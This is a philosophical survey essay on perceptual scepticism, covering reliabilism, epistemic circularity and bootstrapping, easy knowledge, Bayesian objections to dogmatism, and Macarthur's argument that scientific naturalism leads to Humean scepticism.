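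Nishimura sides with Williams, arguing that Stroud has still not explained why the mere possibility of misleading experience should make us treat experience as the basis of everything else. Stroud had agreed with Williams that experience has no such privilege by nature. Nishimura also thinks Stroud missed the point about generality, because Williams can allow that the question about all our knowledge makes sense, as long as we are not obliged to take it seriously. The first criticism is good, but the second is less persuasive, since a person may want to understand human knowledge without being obliged to, and it would be odd to tell her that asking is a mistake.

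The sceptic may be able to avoid this dispute by stating the argument differently. In *Skepticism and Foundationalism* (1997), Vogel asks us to suppose that there are no inner experiences and that we simply form beliefs about the things in front of us. Someone who meets Homer still cannot tell by looking that he is not Rex, his identical twin. Nor could she tell by looking if a computer were acting on her visual system exactly as Homer does. The sceptic needs only the principle that if we cannot distinguish two things, we cannot know by perception which of them we face. This argument does not put experience first, because the sceptic can describe the computer's effects in terms of the retina and the optic nerve.

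A critic can reject the principle by citing Alvin Goldman's example of Henry, who sees a barn from the road. Henry seems to know that it is a barn as long as film-set replicas are few and far away, even though he could not tell it from a replica. The critic will say that the deceptive computer is equally remote. Vogel does not accept this answer, but he observes that foundationalism plays no part in the disagreement.

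Even if the principle is correct, it shows only that we do not know *by perception* that there is no such computer. Williams suggested another way we might know it. He held that some beliefs are "methodological necessities", which we must take for granted in order to investigate anything else, and that they count as knowledge if they are true. Vogel objects by describing physicists who cannot develop a theory unless they assume that a certain mathematical series converges. A mathematician later proves that it does. It seems wrong to say that the physicists knew this before the proof merely because they needed to assume it.

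Vogel also argues against the claim that beliefs on unrelated subjects cannot be justified or undermined together. He imagines that a large manufacturer discovers that its computer chips are likely to fail when sunspots are intense. The chips are in government computers, car engines, satellites and hospital equipment. Beliefs about unemployment, engines, distant stars and a patient's white blood cells do not form a natural subject, but the discovery puts all of them in doubt. A doctor cannot keep trusting her blood analyser just because her field is medicine rather than electronics. The sceptic can make the same argument about our senses, which give us beliefs on every subject.

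This is a good reply to Williams's complaint about generality, but it does not show that the general doubt is justified, because Wontell had found a fault and nobody has announced a comparable one in the senses as a whole. Until the company announced the fault, the doctor was presumably right to trust her analyser. The doctor could also have had the chips tested on equipment of a different make, whereas someone who wonders about all her senses together has to decide whether she may trust them without a test.

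## 1979 to 2006: whether a reliable faculty can vouch for itself

*What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman 1979) is the classic statement of reliabilism. On this view, a person's senses can justify her beliefs before she has tested whether her senses are reliable.

### Beliefs and their causes

Goldman wanted to explain justification without terms like "good reason" or "evident", which need explaining too. He rejected the idea that a belief is justified if the believer cannot doubt it, because an admirer of President Nixon might have been unable to doubt the president's honesty during Watergate despite the most damaging evidence.

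A belief can be unjustified even if it cannot be false. Goldman imagines that a charlatan has taught a man called Humperdink that any statement joining at least forty alternatives with "or" is very probably true. Humperdink comes across such a statement and believes it for that reason, without noticing that the seventh alternative is "I exist". His belief must be true, since he has to exist to believe anything, but he is not justified in holding it.

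In both examples, the belief has a bad cause. Goldman noticed that the causes we think badly of, such as wishful thinking and guesswork, often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. The connection also holds by degrees. Someone who glimpses a mountain goat far away is less justified in believing that it is a goat than someone who has a good look at it from thirty yards, and hasty looks at distant things are more often wrong. His theory therefore has two main clauses:

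- If a belief comes from a process that does not start from other beliefs, such as seeing, it is justified if the process is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true beliefs.
- If a belief comes from reasoning or memory, it is justified if the beliefs it started from were justified and the process is "conditionally reliable", meaning that it mostly produces true beliefs when it starts from true ones.

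Goldman then added a condition. In his example, Jones has genuine memories of being seven, but his parents tell him that he had amnesia at that age and invented the memories later. They are lying, though he has excellent reason to trust them. If Jones ignores what they say, his memories are as reliable as ever, but his beliefs no longer seem justified. Goldman therefore required that the believer have no other reliable process available that would have led him to give up the belief. Jones fails this condition because he could have taken proper account of his parents' testimony, which is a defeater for his beliefs.

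Goldman admitted a gap in the theory. When a man spots a goat, the process that produces his belief could be described as vision, vision at a distance, vision at dusk or vision of an animal. These processes have different success rates, and Goldman could not say precisely which one counts. He also worried about a world in which a kindly demon makes wishful thinking come true. He suggested, among other things, that we call beliefs justified when they come from processes that we *believe* to be reliable. That may well explain how people use the word, but a sceptic can agree and still ask whether those processes are reliable.

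### The premise that reliabilists deny

The standard sceptical argument has two premises. The first is that knowing there is a hand in front of you requires excluding a sceptical hypothesis, such as that you have been dreaming all your life, and the second is that you cannot exclude it. If "excluding" means only that the hypothesis has to be false, a reliabilist can accept the first premise, because a lifelong dreamer's beliefs do not come from a reliable process. But then the second premise means that you are dreaming, and the sceptic has given no argument for that. If "excluding" means having a good reason to reject the hypothesis before trusting your senses, the reliabilist denies the first premise. In *Externalist Responses to Skepticism*, Bergmann describes the reliabilist's basic reply as saying that we need reliably formed beliefs, and that the sceptic is wrong to demand a reason for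 thinking they are reliably formed.

The word "before" matters. A reliabilist who accepts closure has to say that a woman who knows she has a hand can also know that she is not a handless victim of a demon. She can say this, provided that the woman does not have to know about the demon first. Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, constructs a sceptical argument that brings out this point. In outline, it runs:

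1. If you know that no demon is deceiving you, your knowledge rests partly on things you know by perception.
2. To know anything by perception, you must already know that no demon is deceiving you.
3. Therefore you know nothing by perception.

"Already" in step 2 refers to the order of support, not to time. If both premises are true, neither kind of knowledge can come first, so we have neither. Reliabilists reject step 2.

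Alston gave a good argument against requiring that a believer, to be justified by an experience, must also be justified in thinking that such experiences are a reliable guide. If the experience is not enough without this further justification, we can ask whether the two together are enough, or whether the believer must also be justified in thinking that the combination is a reliable guide. It seems arbitrary to demand this once and not again, but if we keep demanding it, the demands never end. At some point a condition has to justify a belief simply by being met, and Alston asked why the experience alone could not do so.

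A sceptic might accept the endless demands and conclude that no belief is justified. But she would then be relying on a version of Agrippa's trilemma, and her argument would no longer involve the demon.

### What a circular argument can justify

Denying step 2 does not show that a person's senses are reliable. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Goldman's theory shows only that knowledge is logically possible, and psychologists have to find out by observation whether people have any.

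Alston argued that observation can settle whether a faculty is reliable, even though this is epistemically circular. Ruth, who tests her eyes with a chart, becomes justified in believing that they are reliable if she is justified in believing her results, the results support her conclusion, and the argument gives the conclusion some justification that it could otherwise have lacked. Circularity seems to threaten the last condition, because if Ruth had to be justified in trusting her eyes before she could be justified in believing any result, her argument would add nothing.

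Alston's solution is to distinguish relying on something in practice from being justified in believing it. Suppose that Ruth is justified in believing that a letter is an E if it looks like an E to her and she has no strong reason to think otherwise. She relies on her eyes in practice, but she need not have any justified belief about them. Her results can then be justified first and can support the conclusion that her eyes are reliable. Goldman's two clauses lead to the same verdict, because seeing and generalising from a large and varied sample are both reliable. Alston claimed only that if the senses are reliable, circularity does not stop us from becoming justified in believing that they are.

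If Ruth realises that she was relying on her eyes all along, she may lose confidence in her argument. Alston thought that this would change how she feels about her reasons but not how good they are. He saw a more serious problem for someone who wants to examine *everything* she relies on. If Ruth sets out to show that she is justified in trusting her eyes, she has to show that she is justified in believing her results. To do that, she needs a principle about when visual beliefs are justified, and on Alston's view she can defend that principle only by showing that she is justified in taking vision to be reliable. That is what she set out to show, so her argument now has its conclusion among its premises. Alston wrote that we can tie down any belief as firmly as we like, but we cannot also tie down the rope, and the rope that holds the rope. He concluded that nobody can fully justify any belief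 in this way.

Contextualists such as John Dewey had also denied that we can justify all our beliefs at once, and Michael Williams later argued similarly. Alston thought that contextualists focused too much on the activity of justifying beliefs. When we justify a belief, we always take something for granted, but what we take for granted may simply *be* justified, whatever the context.

In 1986 Alston thought that a circular argument could show that the senses are reliable, at least to someone who trusts them in practice. But in a later defence of religious experience, he said that attempts to show the reliability of our basic sources get stuck in epistemic circularity, so we cannot show it "in a satisfactory fashion". *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that he was right to be uneasy, and that accepting his view has worse consequences than he realised.

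### The demand for assurance

In *Metaepistemology and skepticism*, Richard Fumerton (1995) complained that externalists answer the sceptic too quickly and easily. "You cannot use perception to justify the reliability of perception!" he wrote (quoted in Pritchard and Ranalli, *On Metaepistemological Scepticism*). Externalists have to allow such attempts, which he called "pathetic" in their circularity, and he took this as a reason to reject externalism.

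Fumerton thinks these arguments lack "philosophical assurance". He compares the philosopher to a child who asks why the sky is blue, hears about wavelengths, and then asks why those wavelengths look blue. The child won't be satisfied with "They just do", and a philosopher who asks why she may trust her senses won't be satisfied to hear that they simply are reliable. Fumerton thinks her questions end only when the fact that makes her belief true is directly before her mind. When she is in pain, for example, the pain itself is before her mind, and he asks what more she could want.

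By this standard, nobody has assurance about physical objects such as hands. Fumerton concludes that we are never directly acquainted with them, because a person hallucinating a hand can have just as much justification for believing that she sees one as someone who really does. His standard is therefore no help against scepticism about the external world. Bergmann doubts that it can provide assurance even about pain. Fumerton admits that people can think a fact is directly before their minds when it isn't. Bergmann imagines a demon who makes this happen with all of someone's beliefs about her own experience, and asks how Fumerton knows that he is not the victim. Fumerton cannot answer that the facts seem to be directly before his mind, because they would seem so to the victim too.

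Bergmann's argument shows that switching to internalism will not provide the assurance Fumerton wants. However, someone who wanted that assurance still lacks it, and learning that nobody else has it may not console her much.

Barry Stroud raised a different objection in papers that followed his dispute with Quine. He argued that externalism leaves a person with a conditional conclusion: "if my faculties are reliable, I know." According to Pritchard and Ranalli, Stroud allowed that someone could know there are external things without knowing that she knew it, but if everyone were in that position, nobody could say whether people have such knowledge. They argue that knowing that we know is required for *understanding* our knowledge, not for having it, so an externalist cannot dismiss Stroud merely by rejecting internalism.

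The externalist can answer that she may go beyond the conditional. She believes that her faculties are reliable, and she has evidence from vision science that justifies this belief if they are. She may therefore assert the "if" clause and draw the conclusion. Stroud will point out that her right to assert it depends on the same condition. A crystal-ball gazer could also say, "If my ball is reliable, I know the future, and my ball tells me that it is reliable." Bergmann lists this among the standard objections to externalism. The externalist can fairly say that the gazer's conditional is true but his ball is useless. To explain how she knows the ball is useless, she will mention what people have seen of its predictions. That is a good enough reason for anyone who trusts eyes more than crystal balls, but it does not show why we should trust eyes more.

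### Roxanne and her fuel gauge

The gazer's argument looks bad even if we trust our senses completely, and Jonathan Vogel found a way to turn this into an objection to reliabilism. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out the example, which Vogel published in 2000. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has never checked it and has no justification for believing either that it is reliable or that it isn't. She reasons as follows:

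1. On the first day, she sees that the gauge reads "full" and comes to believe that the tank is full.
2. She puts these two beliefs together and infers that the gauge was right.
3. On the second day, the gauge reads "¼", so she believes that the tank is a quarter full and infers that the gauge was right again.
4. After ten days she has recorded ten correct readings out of ten, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

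Roxanne has plainly learned nothing about her gauge from this procedure, which philosophers call "bootstrapping". Yet each step satisfies Goldman's clauses. She sees the dial clearly, her beliefs about the tank come from a gauge that is in fact reliable, and generalising from a series of successes is a conditionally reliable way to reason. The extra condition about defeaters does not block her conclusion, because she has no evidence against the gauge. Vogel used the example against reliabilist theories of knowledge, and *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* shows how to apply it to justification.

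Suppose the gauge is right only half the time. Roxanne will still record ten successes out of ten, because she compares each reading with a belief she got from the same reading. She would get this result whether the gauge was good or bad, so it cannot help her decide which it is. If she checked the gauge with a dipstick instead, a gauge that is right half the time would pass ten independent tests only about once in 1,024 attempts, while one that is right 99% of the time would pass about nine times out of ten. Ten successes would then be over 900 times as likely with the good gauge.

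A reliabilist might reply that the procedure as a whole is unreliable, since anyone who used it on every gauge in the country would judge them all reliable. That seems right, but Goldman's theory assesses each step separately, and he never settled how to decide which larger process counts. A simpler repair is to restrict which self-checks can justify a belief. Titelbaum would rule out "no-lose" investigations, which could support a conclusion but never count against it. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) draws on an older discussion in the philosophy of science to argue that fairly modest restrictions protect reliabilism from the objection, and that banning all such reasoning would go too far.

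Using a source to assess itself does seem acceptable in some cases. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* contrasts three ways of doing so. It is foolish to consult a crystal ball about its own accuracy when it is obviously unreliable, and dogmatic to trust a witness merely because he says he is reliable. But if a witness has given a long and detailed account, a careful listener can use it to assess him. The author does not think this has to be a vicious circle, presumably because a long story gives the witness many chances to contradict himself.

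Restrictions like these protect reliabilism from the objection based on Roxanne's case, but they also remove part of what Alston offered. Ruth's chart could not have revealed that she had been dreaming all her life, so as evidence against that possibility, her thirty letters are no better than Roxanne's ten readings. A reliabilist can accept this and still hold that Ruth knows what the letters are, if her eyes are good. But the reliabilist should not add that Ruth's score gives Ruth a reason to reject the possibility that she is dreaming.

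### Easy knowledge without reliabilism

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem extends well beyond reliabilism. In his example, a father tells his son that a table in a shop is red, and the boy asks whether it might be a white table under red lights. The father replies that the table looks red, so it is red, so it is not a white table under red lights. His reasoning is valid, but it does not address the boy's worry. Cohen thought that any theory leads to this "easy knowledge" if it allows a source to give us knowledge before we know that the source is reliable.

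According to *Easy knowledge* (2005), Cohen's own solutions involve distinguishing animal knowledge from a more reflective kind, restricting closure, or denying that someone can combine her basic knowledge into evidence about its source. The paper argues for solutions that need none of these. *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) explains that the problem is hard to dismiss because using a method to certify itself seems deeply wrong, yet it is not obvious why one shouldn't if the method is legitimate. The fuel gauge example suggests an answer for at least some cases. Reading the gauge can be a legitimate way to find out how much petrol is in the tank and still be useless for finding out whether the gauge works.

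Cohen's objection also applies to Pryor, who is not a reliabilist. Pryor holds that when you seem to see a hand, that experience gives you some justification for believing that there is one. You do not need to argue from a premise about your experience or have any prior reason to trust it. The experience is enough unless other information defeats this "immediate" justification. Pryor called his view dogmatism and based it on G. E. Moore's claim to know that he had hands although he could not prove it.

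Pryor doubted that the sceptic could be refuted from premises she accepts, so he tried instead to find a mistake in her argument. Like the reliabilists, he rejected step 2. His view shows that a naturalist can deny the sceptic's demand for prior reasons without making justification depend on reliability. However, for the sake of argument, Pryor also granted step 1, the claim that if we know no demon is deceiving us, our knowledge rests partly on perception. The laws of probability make this claim hard to maintain.

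### What the experience does to the probabilities

Roger White published the best-known version of the probability objection in 2006. Suppose that before the father looks at the table, the probability that it is a white table under red lights is 0.001. If it is, it will certainly look red. If it isn't, suppose that the probability of its looking red is 0.5. He looks, and it looks red. Write H for the trick and E for the table's looking red. By Bayes's theorem, the new probability of the trick is:

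P(H | E) = (1 × 0.001) ÷ (1 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.999) = 0.001 ÷ 0.5005 ≈ 0.002

The probability of the trick has roughly doubled, though it is still tiny, so the father's experience counts slightly in the trick's favour. Whatever the exact numbers, an experience that was not certain beforehand raises the probability of any hypothesis that makes it certain.

The same reasoning limits how sure the father can be that the table is red. If it is red, it is not a white table under red lights, so the probability that it is red cannot be higher than the probability that there is no trick. The probability that there is no trick was 0.999 before he looked and is about 0.998 afterwards, so the probability that the table is red is now at most about 0.998. He must therefore have been at least as confident before looking that there was no trick as he can reasonably be afterwards that the table is red, and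 he cannot have acquired that earlier confidence by looking.

A sceptic can replace the red lights with a demon who gives a handless mind the experience of hands. The demon hypothesis predicts this experience perfectly, so the experience cannot be a reason to reject it. Moore's argument that he has hands, and so is not a handless victim of a demon, then seems backwards.

But the calculation is not an argument for scepticism, because a father who starts with a probability of 0.001 for a trick ends up almost certain that there is none. It shows that his low estimate must come from something other than this look at the table. He can explain it by what he knows about furniture shops, but nobody has comparable information about how often demons deceive people. The sceptic can then ask why we should start with a low probability for the demon.

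*How to Formulate Arguments from Easy Knowledge* argues that White mixed his objection with a separate puzzle about lotteries. A high probability does not always give knowledge. In an example from Burge, in *Entitlement*, someone who knows that nine-tenths of the balls in an urn are red has good reason to believe that the first ball drawn will be red, but does not thereby know it. So a theory might explain why the demon is improbable without explaining how we *know* that there is no demon. The paper argues that the real issue is which beliefs come first in the order of support. Pryor's step 2 is about this issue, and the calculation does not settle it. The calculation shows that the father needs to be confident in advance that there is no trick, but not that this confidence is what makes his experience a reason to believe that the table is red.

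### Three ways to keep perceptual justification

Pryor can use this distinction to keep his main claim, that experience justifies belief in hands without help from a prior reason to reject the demon. This could be true even if we always have such a reason. He does have to give up step 1, which he granted only for the sake of argument. But he had considered several ways of rejecting the demon without using perception, such as arguing that orderly experience is unlikely to come from a dream, and found none fully convincing. In later work he questioned the calculation itself, because a single number may poorly represent the state of someone who has no evidence either way. That is a reasonable doubt about the number 0.001, but he then has to say how such a person should respond to new experience.

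The distinction allows Silins, in *Basic Justification and the Moorean Response to the Skeptic*, to agree with Pryor that Moore's experience directly justifies his belief that he has hands, but to deny that it justifies him in believing that he is not a brain in a vat. The brain in a vat is a modern version of the demon's victim, and receives false signals from a machine. By closure, Moore must have some justification for rejecting the vat hypothesis, but on Silins's view he would have it even without that particular experience. Silins also holds that this justification, though always present, is not part of what makes the experience justify Moore's belief that he has hands. He thinks it is a mistake to treat experience like a fuel gauge, whose reading justifies a belief only when we have background information that the gauge is working.

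This view is consistent with the calculation, and it also explains why Moore's argument seems useless, since its premise gives him no new reason to accept its conclusion. But it is hard to say where the independent justification comes from. Silins mentions three proposals. Cohen has suggested that it is rational to reject sceptical hypotheses without evidence, Vogel that the existence of ordinary objects is the best explanation of our experience, and Crispin Wright that we are entitled to reject the hypotheses for broadly practical reasons. Silins argues only that some such account must be right, and the sceptic can fairly reply that she was asking for that account in the first place.

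Tyler Burge argues that an ordinary perceptual belief can be warranted even if the perceiver has no reason for it. He uses "warrant" for the property that makes a belief fit to be knowledge. Warrant that comes from having reasons is justification, and warrant without reasons is "entitlement". Ordinary perceptual beliefs have entitlement because they come from a competence that tends, and not by accident, to connect them with the things that make them true. Burge therefore agrees with the reliabilists that warrant depends partly on facts outside the believer's mind, although he does not reduce it to a success rate. He criticises earlier philosophers for paying too little attention to the science of perception, and for building defences against scepticism into their accounts of ordinary knowledge: "Undermining scepticism is not a requirement on knowledge."

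Burge denies that entitlement conflicts with the rules of probability or commits anyone to an unacceptable way of confirming that perception is reliable. His account leaves room for both denials. A small child can be entitled to believe that there is a dog in the garden without having any view about deceiving demons, and this does not settle whether an adult may use the dog as evidence against the demon. The account describes the child's knowledge well but offers less to an adult who asks whether *she* is entitled to her beliefs. She will have to investigate whether perception is the right kind of competence, and she will have to rely mostly on perception to do so.

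### When the source is already in doubt

In a 2004 paper, Michael Bergmann proposed a test for when that kind of investigation is harmless. He asks whether the person already doubted the source, or was seriously unsure of it, when she began to rely on it. Suppose a juror suspects a witness of lying and tries to settle the matter by taking his word that he is honest. That circle is harmful because her suspicion takes away her justification for believing anything he says, including that he is honest. If a source was never in question, Bergmann thinks a person can rely on it to form the belief that it is trustworthy, and that belief may be justified.

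The test explains why Alston's argument could help some people and not others, but it cannot be a complete account of circularity, because Roxanne never doubted her gauge and her ten readings were still worthless as a test of it. An acceptable self-check seems to need both a source that is not already in doubt and a procedure that could have given a bad result. Bondy also finds serious difficulties in Alston's and Bergmann's defences of circular arguments.

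In Bondy's example, someone reads Descartes for the first time and starts to wonder whether her senses are reliable. If she finishes the book still trusting them, then by Bergmann's test her source is not in question, and she may go on using it, even to study its own reliability. If she comes to doubt her senses seriously, her perceptual beliefs lose their justification, and an eye test can't restore it because she needs a source independent of perception. If Alston is right that perception is basic, no such source exists, and only people who don't seriously doubt their senses can use the circular argument.

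Here Bergmann is stricter than Alston, who thought that a person's doubts might stop her from drawing a conclusion but would not make her reasons worse. Bergmann's view also has the odd result that a careless reader of Descartes can be better off than a thoughtful one. This would be less odd if the thoughtful reader had a good reason for her doubt, as Jones did when his parents gave him evidence that his memories were false. But the sceptic offers no evidence that anyone is dreaming, only the claim that someone might be and an argument that we must rule this out before we trust our senses.

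So the reader should return to that argument before she looks at any science. If Alston's case against endless demands is sound, it gives her a reason to reject the sceptic's premise, and she can assess his case without first settling whether her eyes are reliable. Once she rejects the premise, the argument no longer gives her a reason to doubt her senses. If her doubt then goes away, Bergmann's test allows her to rely on her senses again and to learn from psychologists where those senses tend to go wrong. If the doubt persists without a reason, she cannot argue herself out of it by citing what she sees.

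Someone whose doubt comes from evidence about her own faculties cannot take this route. Alvin Plantinga has argued that naturalists who believe in evolution are in that position. To answer him, a naturalist has to examine the evidence, not just say that he has described a possibility.

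## 2004: Macarthur's argument that naturalism produces scepticism

Reliabilists, Pryor and Burge all allow experience to justify a person's beliefs before she has shown that the experience is trustworthy. David Macarthur, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, has asked whether scientific naturalists can allow this. In 2004 he argued that scientific naturalism itself produces radical scepticism.

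Macarthur made the argument in "Naturalism and Skepticism", a chapter of De Caro and Macarthur's *Naturalism in Question* (2004). The book's contributors, who include Barry Stroud, Hilary Putnam and John McDowell, criticise scientific naturalism without defending the supernatural. According to Durham University's *Dr David Macarthur*, he left a short career in medicine to write a Harvard doctorate on external-world scepticism, supervised by Putnam, Stanley Cavell and Warren Goldfarb.

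Few philosophers have discussed the argument. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, records one citation of the chapter and 66 of the introduction to the same book. The most useful tests of the argument's premises therefore come from philosophers writing about other subjects, mostly McDowell or Descartes.

### A doubt about reasons

Macarthur distinguishes two kinds of sceptic in *Skepticism, Self-knowledge and Responsibility* (2006). A Cartesian sceptic asks whether we can have a special kind of certain knowledge, which Descartes called *scientia*. This doubt has little practical importance, because we don't need such certainty to act. A Humean sceptic asks whether we have good reason, or any reason at all, for what we believe, including the beliefs we act on every day. If a nurse reads 39 degrees on a thermometer, the Cartesian sceptic says she cannot be absolutely certain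 that her patient has a fever, while the Humean sceptic says she has no more reason to believe it than to believe that he is well.

Macarthur is mainly interested in the Humean doubt. His 1999 doctoral thesis had already described the sceptic as challenging the possibility of rationally justifying beliefs based on sense experience.

Macarthur does not think that Descartes held such a doubt himself. In *The seriousness of doubt and our natural trust in the senses* (2003), he argues that the narrator of the *Meditations* applies very demanding standards and only pretends to suspend belief in what he sees. With one small qualification, the narrator trusts his senses throughout. But a consideration that Descartes used against certainty might also count against more modest claims, and Macarthur finds such a consideration in the First Meditation. He considers it stronger than the argument most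 critics of Descartes attack.

### McDowell on experience and reasons

In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell argued that a purely causal account of experience leaves our beliefs without justification. A man blown into a shop window by a gust of wind is not to blame for breaking the glass, but he had no reason to break it. Similarly, McDowell thought that if experience is merely an impact of the world on our senses, we are not to blame for the beliefs it produces, because we did not control the impact, but we have no justification for them either. In his words, this account offers "exculpations where we wanted justifications" (quoted in Echeverri 2009, *McDowell's Conceptualist Therapy for Skepticism*). Following Wilfrid Sellars, McDowell used the name "Myth of the Given" for the idea that a bare impact could justify a belief.

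Donald Davidson had concluded that experiences cause beliefs but are never reasons for them, since only another belief can be a reason for a belief. McDowell objected that our beliefs might then support one another without being rationally constrained by the world. He proposed that experience already involves concepts. When a woman sees that a cup is on the table, she takes in that fact directly rather than receiving a raw sensation and then interpreting it, and the fact is her reason for believing that the cup is there.

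But she might be hallucinating. Wright (2008), in *Comment on John McDowell's 'The Disjunctive Conception of Experience…'*, agrees with Descartes that a dream of sitting by the fire in one's dressing gown could feel just like doing so. Many philosophers have inferred that the senses give us the same thing in both cases, and therefore something less than a fact about the fire. McDowell called this shared element the "highest common factor" and denied that it exists. On his view, called disjunctivism, the woman either sees the cup or merely seems to see it, and these are different states even if she cannot tell which one she is in.

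McDowell did not claim to prove that she sees the cup. He wanted to show that the sceptic has no good argument that her evidence *always* falls short of the facts, so that we may ignore the doubt rather than answer it. *Disjunctivism and the Urgency of Scepticism* (2011) defends a limited version of this claim. It accepts that disjunctivism does not affect the Cartesian challenge, but argues that disjunctivism undermines a more urgent one, which threatens the idea that experience can acquaint us with the world at all.

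### A causal argument in Descartes

In *McDowell, skepticism and the 'veil of perception'*, Macarthur (2003) replies that McDowell has attacked the wrong argument. Macarthur reads the First Meditation as containing a causal argument for scepticism that depends on a naturalistic conception of sense experience. This argument does not assume that seeing and hallucinating have a common factor, or that people can always tell what is in their own minds. McDowell's criticisms therefore do not affect it, and Macarthur concludes that McDowell and the sceptic are in "an unsatisfactory stand-off".

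*Is Cartesian Skepticism Too Cartesian?* (Vogel 2019) quotes a 1986 passage in which Tyler Burge stated the main idea. There is a causal gap between the world and its effects on us, because different causes could have produced the same physical effects on our sense organs. For example, the same pattern of light could reach a woman's eyes from a cup or from a machine built to imitate one. McDowell may be right that seeing a cup and hallucinating one are different states, but the light is the same in both cases, and her belief depends on what the light does to her eyes.

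### From naturalism to scepticism

If we combine this argument with McDowell's point about reasons, we can see how scientific naturalism might lead to scepticism. The following version is a reconstruction from Macarthur's other work, and his chapter may order or defend the steps differently:

1. If scientific naturalism is true, sense experience is only what scientists find it to be.
2. Scientists find that it is an effect that objects have on a person's sense organs and brain.
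3. Something that is only an effect of this kind can cause a belief but cannot be a reason for it.
4. A person is justified in believing something about the world only if she has a reason for it, and all such reasons come from experience in the end.
5. So if scientific naturalism is true, nobody is justified in believing anything about the world.

The conclusion is Humean because it is that we have no reasons at all, not that our reasons fall short of certainty. It applies to scientists' beliefs, so a naturalist who points to the success of science would have no reason to believe in that success. Jiménez-Rolland reports James Higginbotham's view that there is no hope of deriving the impossibility of scientific knowledge from premises accepted within science. The argument above is an attempt at a similar derivation, although premises 3 and 4 come from philosophy.

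The argument also applies to more naturalists than Stroud's objection did. Stroud argued against Quine's claim that our whole theory of the world is a projection from meagre stimulation. A naturalist can reject that claim and still think of experience as an effect on the brain.

### Whether scientists study reasons

Premise 2 is true of physiology, but physiology is only one science. *The Cognitive Commitments of Naturalism*, a 2005 exchange of letters between Carrier and Macarthur, discusses what a naturalist has to believe. Macarthur says that a consistent naturalist accepts everything that figures in the explanations of any science, from physics to economics. Anthropologists explain rituals by what they mean to people, and psychologists explain actions by people's reasons. Macarthur thinks reasons are hard to reconcile with physicalism, the view that everything is physical, but not with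 naturalism as such. If scientists already recognise reasons, the naturalist can reply to Macarthur's own argument by saying that experiences are sometimes among them.

Macarthur could answer that citing people's reasons to explain what they do doesn't show that those reasons are good. An anthropologist can explain that villagers danced because they thought it would bring rain, without treating the dance as a reason to expect rain. Similarly, a psychologist can report that people treat their experiences as reasons to believe that cups exist, without showing that they are right to do so.

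Richard Carrier, a physicalist, points to scientists who make recommendations. Medical researchers find out how doctors ought to treat patients to cure them, and engineers find out how to build bridges that survive earthquakes. Someone could similarly find out which experiences we ought to rely on to have true beliefs, for instance by comparing what people report in good light and at dusk. A naturalist may say that an experience is a good reason as long as relying on it leads to true beliefs. But the researcher can only make the comparison if she can tell which reports were true, and she relies on her own sight to find that out.

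### Whether a cause can be a reason

Premise 3 depends on the word "only". In the same exchange, Macarthur says that we discover causes by observation, whereas rational relations are a priori and not causal. But one thing can both cause a belief and be a reason for it. Suppose a detective learns that the thief had a key to the safe. Her new belief causes her to suspect the manager, and it is also her reason for suspecting him. It is a reason because of its content, meaning what it represents as true.

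Many naturalists think that experiences have content too. An experience can represent a cup as being on a table, and so support the belief that there is one there. Vogel points out that this view does not require any inner sensation standing between the perceiver and the cup. It also fits scientific practice, since vision scientists routinely describe the brain as representing edges, distances and faces. Naturalists who hold this view do not regard experience as merely a causal impact from outside.

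McDowell would insist that the content must be conceptual, because otherwise the perceiver could not use it as a reason. Echeverri gives a good argument that this does not help against the sceptic. A man who wonders whether he is really seeing a red wall needs to know about the lighting and whether his eyes are working properly. He cannot learn these facts by examining his experience more closely, because they lie outside it, whether or not its content is conceptual. Echeverri adds that McDowell's own perceiver cannot tell whether she is seeing or hallucinating, so in a sense she too has an excuse and not a justification. The sceptic can ask McDowell why more than 1% of the judgments that people base on experience should be true.

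McDowell's later account makes this problem worse. In papers from 2007 and 2008, he said that an experience of a red cardinal makes the bird visually present but need not include the concept of a cardinal. It may involve only things such as shape, position and ways of moving. Echeverri objects that nearly all ordinary judgments then go beyond experience, since people usually judge that something is a bird or their pet, not that it is a moving object of a certain shape.

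### Perception as an instrument

The idea that different causes can have the same effect is harder to deal with, because it also applies to experiences with content. For example, a machine could produce an experience that represents a cup. Vogel made this point without any theory of experience, using the example of the identical twins Homer and Rex, and in 2019 he defended it by comparing perception with instruments.

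We cannot learn from an instrument which of two causes is present if both would make it respond in the same way. A loose petrol cap and a bad spark plug both turn on a car's warning light, so a driver cannot know from the light alone which one caused it. Suppose a thermometer is accurate from 0 to 100 degrees, but gives a reading between 80 and 90 when the temperature is higher. If it reads 87, we cannot know from the reading whether the temperature is 87 or over 100.

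Vogel argues that perception has the same limits as an instrument, even if we see things directly and do not infer them from a reading. In his example, Charlie wants to watch an opera on television. Instead of looking at the screen, he plugs the television's cable into a port in his head, which feeds the signal to the visual part of his brain. He then experiences the opera without looking at a screen or making any inference, but he is no better at telling a real opera from a video game than someone who watches the screen.

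Many philosophers will say that the principle is too strict. Even if a short circuit can set off a burglar alarm, the owner may still know from the alarm that someone has broken in, as long as short circuits are rare enough to ignore. In reply, Vogel offers the sceptic a weaker principle, which applies Nozick's condition only to perception: you know something by perception only if your senses would have been in a different state had it been false. A woman can then know by perception that there is a cup in front of her, but not that she isn't a brain in a vat.

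Vogel thinks she could not learn that she is not a brain in a vat by deducing it from the fact that there is a cup. Suppose the alarm sends its owner the text message "There is an intruder." An engineer reprograms her phone to work out what follows from this message and add, "Not a short circuit." The alarm cannot detect short circuits, so she learns nothing new from the extra words, and she would learn no more by making the same inference herself. Vogel still rejects scepticism. He believes that we know we are not brains in vats, but that this knowledge must come from some source other than perception or deductions from it.

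Vogel's arguments are about knowledge, and a Humean sceptic needs to show something stronger. The warning light may not let the driver know that her petrol cap is loose, but it gives her a good reason to check the cap if loose caps are much more common than bad spark plugs. To reach Macarthur's conclusion, the sceptic must add that we have no reason to think cups are more common than deceptive machines, which is a claim about what we may assume before we look rather than about how perception works.

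The causal argument also seems to have little to do with scientific naturalism. Macarthur says that it depends on a naturalistic conception of sense experience, but its main assumption is just that we perceive things because they affect our sense organs. Descartes believed this, and liberal naturalists have no reason to deny it. Vogel thinks that even disjunctivists who deny that seeing is a causal relation should accept that we could not perceive the world if it did not affect our senses.

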